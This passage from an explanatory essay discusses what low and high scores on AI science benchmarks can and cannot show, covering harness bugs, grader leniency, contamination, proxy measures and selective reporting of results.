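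A low score doesn't always mean that agents needed more time, however. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had six days to investigate one question from a research paper, with a computing budget based on what the paper's authors thought an agent would need. One agent still made no progress, and a lack of time or computing is a weak explanation for that.

A low score could also have other explanations. Two-thirds of the people the researchers surveyed thought limitations of the harness might explain a failed run, and the researchers had to fix a bug in it. They also note that Anthropic had deliberately limited one model, Claude Fable 5, in its ability to do advanced AI research. A low score for that model would partly reflect that decision. Even so, agents have become much better at reproducing published research, and the researchers take the contrast as a sign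 that open-ended research is particularly difficult for them.

### Conclusions that a low score can support

The cause of a failure matters less to someone deciding whether to leave a system unsupervised. If the system is wrong three times in four, its user needs to check the answers, whether the model reasoned badly or the questions were unanswerable. On SciPredict, the models were usually wrong, and their stated confidence did little to show which predictions were correct. A laboratory therefore shouldn't cancel an experiment because one of these models has predicted the result. This applies to the tested models on similar tasks, and a newer model or a better harness would need its own test.

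A low score can also show which of two models is better if both took the same test under the same conditions. The share of answerable questions is then the same for both, and a fair grader should accept their derived answers at about the same rate. If one model scores 24% and the other 17%, and the grader accepts few wrong answers, the first model derives about 1.4 times as many answers as the second. In the invented test above, these scores would mean that the models derived the answers to 70% and 50% of the answerable questions, but a tester could calculate the ratio without knowing how many questions were answerable.

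Equal conditions are hard to arrange. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated universe, limits an agent to 200 actions whichever harness it uses, but does not count the additional calls that some harnesses make to the model. The comparison is fair to a scientist whose experiments are expensive and whose computing is cheap, but would be less fair to someone who pays mainly for computing.

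Researchers can also trace a low average to a specific weakness by looking at where the model fails. On SDE, for example, GPT-5 did far worse on NMR spectra than on retrosynthesis, although the question formats also differed. Comparing the same model on the same tasks under two conditions gives stronger evidence, because the predictability ceiling stays the same. Sehwag and colleagues did this by varying the background facts that models received. Most did worse with facts the models had written themselves, even when they also had the specialists' list, so they evidently had trouble telling useful facts from misleading ones. Sehwag and colleagues also found that the wrong predictions mainly involved factual and logical mistakes rather than misunderstandings of the task.

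### The same caution for high scores

A high score can also have several causes. A grader that accepts every correct answer and 30% of the wrong ones turns a true score of 50% into 65%, and contamination can raise a score too.

Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 93% on PoseBusters, a test of predicting how a small molecule fits into a protein, compared with 50% for the specialised program DiffDock-L. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its scores may partly reflect memorisation because the structures in the tests were public. Its best internal model did much worse than the specialised program ESMFold2 at predicting a protein's whole structure from its amino acids, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.93 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

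A test may also measure a convenient substitute for the result that matters. On MotifBench, which asks for proteins built around a given structural feature, 43.7% of the internal model's designs met the standard, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. 凤凰网 reports that a computer assessed these designs and that nobody has yet confirmed the result in a laboratory.

Companies can also choose which results to publish. Kearns cites a study that found selective reporting had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. If a company tests 20 versions of a model and publishes only the best score, some of that score will be due to luck.

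Honest reports of the same experiment can give very different success rates. Claude's designs included a binder for 14 of the 15 targets (93%), but only 27% of all the designs bound. Among the designs that Claude had ranked first, 49% did. A laboratory with one target and enough money to test 30 designs would care most about the 93%, while one that could afford to test only one design should look at the 49%.
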